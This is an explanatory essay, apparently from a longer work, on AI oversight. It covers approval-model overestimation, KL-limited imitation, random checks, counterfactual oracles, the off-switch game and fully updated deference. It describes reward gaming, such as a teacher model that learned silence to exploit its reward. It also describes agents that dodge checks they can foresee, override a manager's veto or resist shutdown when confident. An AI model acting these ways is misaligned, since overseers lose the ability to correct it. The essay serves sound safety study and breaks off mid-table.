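An agent that models the manager's approval can write many plans and choose the one with the highest predicted approval. This selects for overestimates. Suppose the agent drafts 100 settlements for the owner of the scratched lamp, and the manager would rate each of them 7 out of 10. The agent's predictions are right on average, with independent errors whose standard deviation is 1. The highest prediction will be about 9.5 on average, so the agent will overrate its chosen plan by about 2.5 points. The overestimate would be about 1.5 points with 10 plans and about 3.9 with 10,000.

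The approval model can therefore be accurate on average over all plans but overrate nearly every plan the agent carries out. Checking its calibration on randomly chosen plans won't reveal this. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal it if the models' errors are independent, because the other models will rate the chosen plan at about 7.

A second model can also rescore the winner, but it has the same limitation. If its errors correlated with the first model's at 0.77, as in the forecasting study, it would still overrate the winner by about 1.9.

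Another remedy is to move every prediction towards the average. If the plans' true ratings average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is halfway between 7 and the prediction. But this requires knowing how large the errors are, and they are probably larger for unusual plans, which a wide search finds in large numbers.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who set up a "real" reward and a simpler "proxy" that closely matched it on a model's ordinary behaviour. As they optimized the model for the proxy, the real reward followed a roughly quadratic curve and eventually fell.

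### Staying close to an imitator

A common safeguard is to let the agent seek reward only while its behaviour stays statistically close to that of a trusted policy. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent always takes an action to which the trusted policy gives probability p, the divergence is log(1/p), which is infinite for an action the trusted policy never takes.

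In practice, the designer has only a learned imitation of the trusted policy. Suppose the manager would never sign away all future claims against a supplier, but the imitator's uncertainty leaves a one-in-a-million probability that she would. Signing then adds only about 14 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, measured with natural logarithms. A limit of 20 nats would allow it, although the agent's divergence from the manager herself would be infinite. Training ensures only that the imitator gives high probability to what she does, so it may also give some probability to what she would never do.

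Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is hard to avoid for an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives more weight to shorter programs. For any hypothesis about the manager, there is another that makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, such as the arrival of a letter in Latin, and then predicts that the manager will do whatever earns the most reward. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight, and no data from before the letter can reduce this ratio. Once the letter arrives, the agent can maximize reward with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

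More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe budget more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Limiting total variation distance, another measure of closeness, would be worse, because the only actions to become more likely would be those that score highest on the flawed reward, even if the imitator were a perfect copy of the manager.

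They also trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation with a student played by another copy of the model. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and the total budget for each conversation was 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

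The teacher used up most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little of the rest, because the imitator predicted more silence. This resembles self-delusion, since the imitator treated the agent's silence as evidence about what kind of teacher was speaking. A novelty signal based on the same predictions would probably have reacted at the start and then stopped.

The theorem is about an idealized imitator that nobody could run. The experiment used only a few training runs, and its outcome was bad but not catastrophic. The experiment also doesn't confirm the theoretical argument's step that the policies which earn the most reward are simple, since silence would be simple whatever reward it earned.

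The proposed remedy is to measure closeness to the cautious imitator instead. As long as the true hypothesis is in its top set, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the manager does, so the agent's divergence from her can't exceed its divergence from the imitator. If she would never sign the settlement, the divergence is again infinite for an agent that might sign it. However, the imitator's probabilities may be so low that every action would exceed the agent's divergence limit, and the agent has to ask. The limit may also rule out a good plan that the manager would never have thought of, even if she would have approved of it at once.

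## Can random checks replace regular queries?

Random checks can find confident errors because they select cases regardless of the agent's confidence. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano proposed a form of oversight that needs very few such checks. Whenever the system needs its overseer's judgement, it consults her at random with a small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it consults her, it acts on its prediction of what she would say if consulted.

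The system acts on its prediction even when the coin lands heads and the overseer is consulted, so she can answer days later. Her answer may come too late to stop the action, but it can still correct the model. The consultation checks a decision the agent has already made, whereas a refund agent that queries the manager waits for her decision. At a thousand requests a week, a probability of 0.001% means about one check every two years, and 1% means ten a week.

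### An unpredictable coin and a slow overseer

An agent that could foresee the coin could predict the manager carefully on heads and do anything on tails, and its record would still look perfect. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that an unpredictable coin rules this out. The designer picks cases for checking only after the agent has decided them, so the checked cases are a random sample of all cases. A learner that behaves well on the checked cases must therefore behave well on the others, at least on average. Records collected in advance don't guarantee this, because they may contain false cues or be out of date.

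The overseer can also think for much longer about each case. With ten checks a week, the manager has time to ring the hospital and look up the customer's earlier claims. The agent then learns to predict what she would decide after an hour's thought, which may be better than a decision made between two phone calls. To test this, Christiano suggests having people deliberate at length about some recorded decisions, then comparing how well the AI and a human predict the outcome. He thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker if the AI predicts it better.

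A strong enough predictor might not need a real overseer, since it could predict what someone would say if they had been trained for the job. Christiano gives two reasons to keep some real consultations anyway. The first is to keep people in practice, because someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what they are supposed to do. One person could stay in practice by overseeing thousands of machines and reviewing a few decisions a day. The second is to collect training data. A sophisticated system may need little, just as anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them. A weaker system may need regular consultations, though many similar systems can share the answers.

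### How many errors get through

A checking rate of 0.001% is very low for catching errors. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays for every espresso machine ruined by limescale, and the manager checks each decision with probability c. On average, the agent makes 1/c − 1 wrong refunds before the manager checks one, which is 99 at a rate of 1% and 99,999 at 0.001%. Christiano gives the figure for 1% in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016) and says these unchecked errors are probably the biggest reason to choose a significant rate.

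The average number of wrong refunds before one is checked doesn't depend on how often the agent errs, which affects only how long the errors take to surface. With two limescale claims a week, the first check on one comes after about a year, and with twenty a week it comes after five weeks. Either way, at $40 per refund, the shop has paid out about $4,000 by then. At a check rate of 0.001%, it would have paid about $4 million, and with two claims a week the first check would take nearly a thousand years. These are averages, and even at a check rate of 1% there is about a 5% chance that the first 300 wrong refunds all go unchecked.

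The arithmetic also assumes that one correction is enough. Ten unrelated kinds of error would produce about a thousand wrong actions, because each kind needs its own correction. A confident model may also need several corrections for a single kind. After the manager changed her mind about cracked kettles, the agent needed to see 11 refusals before it would ask her again. If checked at a rate of 1%, it would make about 1,100 wrong refunds before seeing that many.

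More checks catch errors sooner but take more of the manager's time. Let q be the cost of a check, w the cost of a wrong action, T the number of decisions and K the number of kinds of error. The checks cost c × T × q, and the wrong actions cost about K × w/c if one correction fixes each kind. The total is lowest when

c = √(K × w/(T × q)).

If an agent handles 50,000 requests a year, can make five kinds of error, and each mistake costs 20 times as much as a check, the best rate of random checks is about 4.5%, or 45 a week. With the same costs and kinds of error, a rate of 0.001% would be best only for about a trillion requests. The formula applies only to errors that recur often enough for a check to find them.

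### When one error is too many

Random checks offer almost no protection against a disaster that a single wrong action can cause. If the agent is about to sign a ruinous settlement with the supplier, a 1% checking rate leaves a 99% chance that the decision goes unchecked. Even if it is selected for a check, the manager's answer may come after the agent has signed. A harmful hypothesis that predicts well until one valuable moment would usually escape detection for the same reason, even though it couldn't predict which decisions would be checked.

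In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano explains when it is enough to correct errors afterwards. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. He aims for the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that does what people want, to grow at most in proportion to ρ × k × √T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision and k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. For kettles, ρ is about $40. For a settlement that could bankrupt the shop, the bound could exceed everything the shop owns, so it would guarantee nothing.

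Low stakes don't make a situation safe if people can't understand the decisions. Christiano warns that things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Even when cases are chosen at random, the overseer will find only the errors they can recognise.

### Combining checks with queries

Querying the expert when the agent is unsure is a much better use of the expert's time than random checks, provided the agent's doubts are well founded. Suppose the refund agent handles a thousand requests. It is unsure about 50 and would get 15 of them wrong. It is confident about the other 950 but gets 10 of those wrong. Querying the manager about the 50 avoids 15 errors, while having her review 50 requests chosen at random finds 1.25 errors on average.

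But those queries would reveal none of the 10 confident errors. So the agent can query the manager about the doubtful requests before it acts, and she can also check ten of the other 950 at random. If the pattern repeats every week, she will find a confident error about once every nine or ten weeks. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also combines random queries with queries in unfamiliar situations, and its guarantee depends on both.

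The random checks also measure how often the agent is wrong when it acts alone. If the manager agrees with 300 randomly chosen decisions in a row, she can be 95% confident that she would disagree with fewer than 1% of all the decisions the agent makes alone, as long as the mix of requests stays the same.

Checking all confident decisions at the same rate can still waste most of the checks. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano describes a system that must say whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. During training, the designer asks the same question about each half of the range and tests whether the answers are consistent. The designer then picks one half at random and repeats the process, down to a single number that a person can check by hand. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its overall answer is wrong every time, but the process reaches the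 number 1 in only one run out of 8,000. Christiano concludes that the designer needs a way to focus on the cases most likely to be surprising.

The manager could, for example, check 20% of confident refunds above $500 and 1% of the rest. On average, only four wrong refunds for expensive cameras would go unchecked before she caught one. No rate should be zero, because the designer may be wrong about which cases are safe. To estimate total errors, she would count each error found at the 1% rate as 100 and each found at the 20% rate as five. For a settlement that the shop can't undo, the agent should wait for her answer every time.

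Designers can also look for dangerous cases before they arise. *Online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes* draws test cases from a distribution that serves as a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail. This requires a training phase in which failures do no harm. According to Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the search can take too much computation when catastrophic behaviour is extremely rare.

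### Counterfactual oracles

If the manager sees the agent's prediction before she answers a check, she may go along with it. The agent would then look accurate because it had influenced her. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) addresses a more general form of this problem. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. If it is rewarded for accurate forecasts, it may get the most reward by giving a self-fulfilling forecast, or an answer that persuades people to give it more control.

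A counterfactual oracle can earn reward only during an erasure, a rare random event in which nobody reads its answer. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. For example, if the oracle gives an answer o about a quantity F, its reward could be −(F − o)² during an erasure and zero otherwise. Its best answer is then E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers.

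Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions but stayed above zero when people did. This is a drawback for an investor who wants to know the actual profit, but not for a refund agent, which should predict what the manager would decide without the agent's influence.

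Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained that an erasure means selecting a case for training, and that Christiano's scheme is a counterfactual oracle that predicts a person. The person may see the question but must answer it without any influence from the oracle.

Dai doubted that this makes an oracle safe. An imperfect prediction of a person might behave like a person with different values, and a trained model might pursue something other than accuracy on the current case. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a capable model could tamper with the physical system that scores it. Christiano replied that ordinary training wouldn't optimize for tampering, so the problem is which goals the trained model ends up with. Dai concluded that the designer would need a model that acts as if it couldn't affect the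 correct answer, even if it could, but was unsure whether training could produce one.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle that plans as if its answers will be erased, although people can read every real answer. This addresses the incentive to manipulate readers. But imagining an erasure doesn't show what a real manager would have decided, so a refund agent would still need real checks.

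### Choosing queries by expected information gain

Before the cautious imitator, Cohen had suggested that a Bayesian agent query the expert when the expected information gain from her answer exceeds a limit ε. This gain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's weights on its hypotheses after the answer and its current weights. If it doesn't query, the agent draws an action from the weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions.

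The expected gain also equals the weighted average divergence of the hypotheses' predictions from that combined prediction. So if the agent doesn't query and the true hypothesis has weight w, the true hypothesis's prediction diverges from the combined prediction by at most ε/w. For the lenient, moderate and strict hypotheses about the manager, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected gain is about 0.16 bits. Like the cautious imitator, this agent stops asking once its hypotheses agree, even if the manager's decisions vary.

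This rule can still miss confident errors. Suppose the only hypothesis that correctly predicts a refusal for limescale has a weight of one in 10,000, and all the others predict a refund with certainty. The expected gain is about 0.0015 bits, so with ε = 0.01 the agent doesn't ask. Random checks at 1% would reveal the error after about 99 wrong refunds. They would also measure the agent's accuracy across all requests, whereas high accuracy on the queries it chose might not carry over to the rest.

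### Is a predicted meeting enough?

A discussion of *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) raised the question of whether overseers still need to meet if an AI can accurately predict what they would decide. The paper found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was better than relying on either alone. In the accompanying forum post of the same title, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues argued that people must stay involved because human values change and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations.

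A commenter named Charlie replied that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict before each important decision and treat the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Charlie added that a real meeting gives the AI more opportunity for manipulation than predicting the verdict within its own decision process.

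Sophie Bridgers, replying for the researchers, asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. She accepted that people could be less involved if an evaluation showed the predictions were accurate. But some monitoring would probably still be necessary, because values change and systems drift. An AI might also behave differently in use than it did in training.

Charlie's conclusion follows if the prediction is accurate, but Bridgers is right that people need evidence that it is. They could use Christiano's coin to get it, by having the committee meet on a random sample of real decisions without the AI knowing in advance which ones. The argument about manipulation is weaker. An AI that searches for proposals the predicted committee would approve may find one that would mislead the real committee, and an accurate prediction would then include the mistaken approval.

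Collecting the evidence would also take a long time when decisions are rare. A committee that met three times a year would need a century to reach 300 verdicts, and even if the AI agreed with every one, that would show only that it was probably wrong less than 1% of the time.

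## Will an agent that is unsure what people want keep asking?

A designer imposes query thresholds and random checks on the agent. Some alignment researchers hope to build an agent that has its own reason to ask, because it wants to do what people want but isn't sure what that is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such an agent would let a person veto its plans or switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal usually can't achieve that goal after being switched off, so it has an incentive to disable the switch even if nobody designed it to protect itself.

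### The off-switch game

In the game, the agent is considering an action. It can take the action at once, propose it to a human and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Both players get the action's value to the human if the agent takes it, and zero otherwise. The human knows this value, but the agent doesn't.

Suppose the refund agent considers sending a voucher to everyone who bought a kettle from the bad batch. If the manager cares most about keeping customers, the vouchers are worth 10 to her, in units of $100. If she cares most about this month's cash, they are worth −40. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to the first case, so sending the vouchers without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. If it asks, she approves in the first case and vetoes in the second, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

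Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by waiting for a human who always judges correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This gain is the value of information, and it depends on the agent treating a veto as evidence about what the human wants. If she vetoed at random, waiting would never be better than the best choice the agent could make alone.

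The gain from asking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. When it is 99% sure that the vouchers are worth 10, sending them is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 9.9, a gain of 0.4. If a query costs 0.5, or $50 of the manager's time, the agent should send them without asking. The theorem assumes that asking is free, which rules this case out. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results need this assumption.

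### A human who makes mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Suppose the manager judges wrongly one time in ten, whether or not the vouchers should be sent. When the agent is 90% sure, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 40 = 7.7, still more than the 5 from acting alone. When it is 99% sure, asking is worth 8.87 and acting is worth 9.5, so the agent sends the vouchers without her approval, even if asking is free. The two options are worth the same when the agent is about 97.3% sure.

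A veto would also affect the two agents differently. It would lower the first agent's confidence from 90% to 50%. The vouchers would then be worth −15 on average, so that agent would obey. It would lower the second agent's confidence only from 99% to about 92%. The vouchers would still be worth 5.8 on average, so that agent would override her if it could.

Sometimes an agent should override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the case in which the agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

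gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, averaged over the agent's belief, and C is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. As the agent learns, σ² shrinks towards zero and only the expected loss from the human's mistakes remains, so an agent that is certain of the action's value defers only to someone who never errs.

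A designer could keep the agent less certain than its evidence justifies, but this makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### A human who can't see everything

Even a human who never makes a mistake may lack information that the agent has. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a woman asks an agent to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

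| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, her best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

If the agent could tell the manager which code it had, she could make every decision as well as the two of them could together. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows. But giving the human only some of the information she lacks can make the agent defer less, and so can giving the agent less information. So a designer can't assume that a slightly better-informed manager will receive more queries.

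### Is deference guaranteed?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, reassesses the argument and concludes that uncertainty about people's preferences doesn't ensure that an agent will defer. In his main example, an assistant can book a hotel for a traveller. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, booking without asking is better. Her answer might mislead because a noisy line garbles it, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. For any error rate above zero, an agent that is confident enough won't defer.

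Such an agent might still listen. If the traveller's answers are misleading 2% of the time, the assistant loses nothing by hearing her answer, as long as it can ignore what she says. But it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth uses this to distinguish deferring from learning, since an agent can value information about people's wishes without letting them decide.

Neth argues that an agent is right to overrule unreliable answers only if its prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but they would now have to specify a reasonable prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

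The hotel example supports his argument. When 2% of answers are misleading, the assistant expects to gain only about 0.3 by not asking. But if the correct belief were that the value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, not asking would leave the traveller about 7.5 worse off on average. Most of the danger comes from a bad prior, and the agent can't account for that danger when it calculates whether to ask.

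Neth also questions whether real agents would always value learning. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update wrongly can have good reason to refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can also refuse it, because evidence can be misleading.

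These arguments refute a guarantee, but they don't show how often an agent would fail to defer. Neth thinks there is no good reason to expect such failures to be extremely rare, and he notes that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

### When the agent has learned all it can

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, in which a human and an AI system share a payoff that depends on the human's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind such games: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

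In an early version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI acts on the human's behalf while it infers her goals, so it can ask questions, and she can choose her actions to teach it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already aims at a human's utility, and that building such an AI is a difficult open problem.

An agent that asks people what they want only because it is unsure has no reason to ask once it has learned everything it expects to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game and founded the Center for Human-Compatible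 AI (CHAI).

The problem can arise before the agent has finished learning. Suppose the manager reaches for the off switch, and the agent has two equally likely theories of what she wants. Acting on the right theory is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one 0, so a guess is worth 0.5. If letting her take over is worth 0.6, the agent prefers that to guessing. But it may be able to keep running, find out which theory is right and then act on it. If that is worth 0.95, the agent has a reason to resist the switch while it is still unsure.

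Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If there are other sources, the agent might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on which other sources are available as well as on the agent's calibration.

### Sure of the wrong preferences

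An agent that stops asking may do no harm if it has learned the manager's preferences correctly, but it is dangerous if it has learned the wrong ones. Suppose a household agent is 99.9% sure that its owner loves vanilla ice cream, and he asks for chocolate. The agent believes that some people are embarrassed by plain tastes, so it attributes his request to that bias and brings vanilla.

Whether he can ever correct the agent depends on how it models his protests. Suppose it thinks that 5% of vanilla lovers would ask for chocolate, compared with 95% of chocolate lovers. One protest lowers its confidence in vanilla to about 98.1%. If it treats each protest as independent evidence, its confidence falls to about 13% after the third. But if it thinks that embarrassment is a lasting trait that would make him give the same answer every time, its confidence stays at 98.1% however often he protests.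 And if it has no hypothesis in which he loves chocolate, it can never conclude that he does.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which an agent loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because a programmer made an error in the set of possible preferences. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent handles shutdown properly under four conditions. One is that the human never requests a shutdown when it would be better to continue, so a manager who sometimes panics would break it. Another is that the agent knows everything the human bases the decision on, which would not hold if the manager acted on a supplier's phone call that the agent didn't know about.

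An agent can also include the right preferences among its hypotheses but be wrong about how people act on them. Steinhardt and Evans simulated this for inverse reinforcement learning. Alice has nine days to write a paper, cares about finishing it, and puts it off until the last day. One model assumed that she plans optimally apart from random slips. After six days of delay, it gave a very high probability that the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now treated her whole record as random slips. A second model allowed for people who give too much weight to the present, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

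An assistant using the first model might have cancelled Alice's submission on the sixth day without asking her, and the correction would have come too late.

Good predictions don't show that a model has inferred the right goals either. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which he enjoys boredom predicts 99% of his days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details could be less accurate, even though only this model would predict that he'd take a shortcut if one appeared.

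In their hardest case, Bob smokes and would continue to smoke even if a treatment could cure his addiction. A theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but an assistant still shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. More observations of Bob can't settle whether he values smoking or is merely addicted, because both theories predict the same actions. Similarly, even if the refund agent predicted every decision the manager made, that wouldn't prove it knew what she was trying to achieve.

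### When disobedience pays

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how such errors affect an agent that receives orders and may disobey them. The agent treats each order as evidence about what the human wants, then takes the action it currently estimates is best for her. If its model is correct and she sometimes gives a suboptimal order, the best such agent gets better results for her than one that always obeys. As it learns, it comes to follow only her optimal orders.

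In simulations, each person's preferences were weights on ten features of each action. An agent whose model left out some of these features disobeyed more than it should have, and it could do worse than an agent that always obeyed. An agent whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than one with the correct model, but it still reached the best possible result in the long run.

A simple case shows why missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose the refund agent can offer a voucher for $10, $20 or $30, and in its model the manager can only prefer larger vouchers or smaller ones. She orders $20. Neither preference makes $20 the best choice, so the agent treats her order as a mistake and offers $10 or $30. A model that also had a feature for how far the amount is from some ideal could explain the order.

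Some errors in the model matter less. If the agent uses the single set of weights that best explains her orders, a wrong estimate of how often she makes mistakes doesn't change what it does. The same error can change what a fully Bayesian agent does, because that agent averages over all possible weights. The Bayesian agent would do better with a perfect model, but a designer who doubts the model may prefer the simpler method.

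### What the two sides disagree about

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell argues that an agent should never become certain of something false about people's preferences, which could happen only if its prior gave the truth zero probability. The cautious imitator's guarantees also depend on the prior not ruling out the truth. Russell adds that gathering information is itself an action, so unless it is certain to be harmless, the agent has the usual reason to let people veto it. If the prior left out the true preferences but included some that would give people 99.9% of the value, he thinks the result would still be "probably way better than their own unaided efforts".

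Yudkowsky replies that an agent can stop learning while it is still uncertain, once more evidence isn't worth gathering. It then acts on the average of its remaining theories. For any learning rule people can now write down, he expects this average to be so far from what they want that acting on it would destroy everything they value. A perfect rule would produce an agent that does what people want, but even that agent wouldn't let them edit the rule.

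Russell's 99.9% is a share of the value, not the model's accuracy. A small error in the model can cause a large loss, as it would if Alice's assistant cancelled her paper because its model left out one common human weakness. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the central question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

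Rohin Shah defends assistance games as a precise statement of what people should want from an AI, though not as a method of building one. He doesn't mind that a well-specified agent might refuse to let someone switch it off, just as parents who care about an angry toddler don't grant his wish that they were dead. He also doesn't mind that the agent eventually pursues a fixed goal, because it would take great care to get the goal right. An agent with a billion years ahead of it could spend a thousand of them learning one more fact about people's preferences, if there was more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of the result.

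Shah accepts that this defence applies only to agents with the right model of how behaviour reflects preferences. He also accepts that the margin for error may be narrow, though he isn't sure it is, because people leave plenty of evidence that they don't want to be murdered. He doesn't work on these methods, mainly because there is no known way to ensure that a system trained with deep learning reasons like this.

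According to Paul Christiano, being unsure about people's preferences doesn't keep an agent correctable after it has seen all the evidence, a problem called fully updated deference. The designer still needs a way of learning preferences that reaches the right answer. Many researchers think finding one is very hard and hope that a correctable agent would let them avoid having to, but uncertainty alone doesn't make that possible. Someone who expects the agent to go on learning for a long time, or expects better models of human error to arrive soon enough, can remain optimistic. Christiano reports that Russell hopes cognitive science will keep up with AI.

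### Testing the model or fixing the veto

One remedy is to give the agent more hypotheses. The results of Milli and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure which features matter should include too many rather than too few. Nonparametric models go further by becoming more complex as data come in. Another method, safe Bayes, makes the agent learn less from each observation when its hypotheses fit badly, so it takes longer to become confident in a wrong one. None of these methods would help with Bob, whose behaviour fits two theories equally well.

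Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it fits its model to that order alone and checks whether the fitted model would have chosen the ordered action. A good model should almost always pass, because some set of preferences should explain any single order. If the model fails too often, the agent keeps obeying. In their simulations, agents with missing features did better with this test than without it, and agents with complete models did just as well. The test would catch the manager's $20 voucher but not the first model of Alice, which could explain each day she put off her paper.

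Other researchers want deference that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about preferences. Carey suggests relying on one small module that people can verify, rather than on an entire prior. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities to guarantee deference in Garber and colleagues' version of the game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances, which would allow different rules for a manager and a toddler.

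For the refund agent, the designer could make the manager's veto final. With the voucher numbers, if the agent is right to be 99% sure, this rule costs 9.5 − 8.87 = 0.63 per proposal, or $63, not counting the manager's time. If the true probability is only 90%, the rule gains 7.7 − 5 = 2.7, or $270. The rule is therefore worth having if there is at least a 19% chance that the true probability is 90% rather than 99%. The designer has to estimate that chance independently, because the agent's own calculation is based on the 99% being correct.

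## How well do language-model agents judge when to ask?

A manager can veto only the proposals that reach her, and a language-model agent usually decides which ones do. Such an agent has no list of weighted hypotheses about her and often no explicit query threshold. Its model of her is mostly implicit, and it predicts what she would want from its training, her instructions and the current request. If it refunds the camera without asking, it has acted on such a prediction, but nobody can look up the probability behind it. Researchers therefore have to infer from its behaviour how accurate its predictions are and how confident it must be before it acts.

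### Predicting one person's answers

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, using a long record of that person's earlier answers. People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers compare a twin's accuracy with how consistently the person answers the same questions on two occasions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built by Park and colleagues in 2024 reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 86% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. Another set of twins, which used Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers per person, was right 71.7% of the time, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark.

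The second result implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, but a predictor could be right more often. Suppose the manager gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two of her answers then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts her usual answer is right 90% of the time. So the 87.7% figure may overstate how close the twins are to the best possible prediction.

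Digital twins can also be too similar to each other. In one comparison in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people and their twins answered questions about quantitative and intuitive skills. The average scores were close, but the twins' scores varied less than the people's, possibly because the language model pulled each twin towards the model's own average. A refund agent with this tendency would predict the decisions of a typical manager, and would be wrong where this manager is unusual, as she is about limescale.

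Most agents have much less information about their users than these twins had. To decide when to ask, an agent also needs to distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones, and a twin's average accuracy doesn't show whether it can do this.

### When eight models choose to act

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested that decision in a smaller and a larger language model from each of four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The models were given five of the viewer's earlier ratings in the film task and the guest's number of previous cancellations in the hotel task.

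Each test had two turns. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or ask a person to decide. Most prompts included a signal of how accurate the prediction was likely to be, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. Comparing prompts with different signals showed how often each model asked at each level of accuracy. The researchers fitted a straight line to these results and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would ask half the time.

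The last column of the table applies the query-threshold formula in reverse to show how many times worse than a query a mistake would have to be for each threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 queries |
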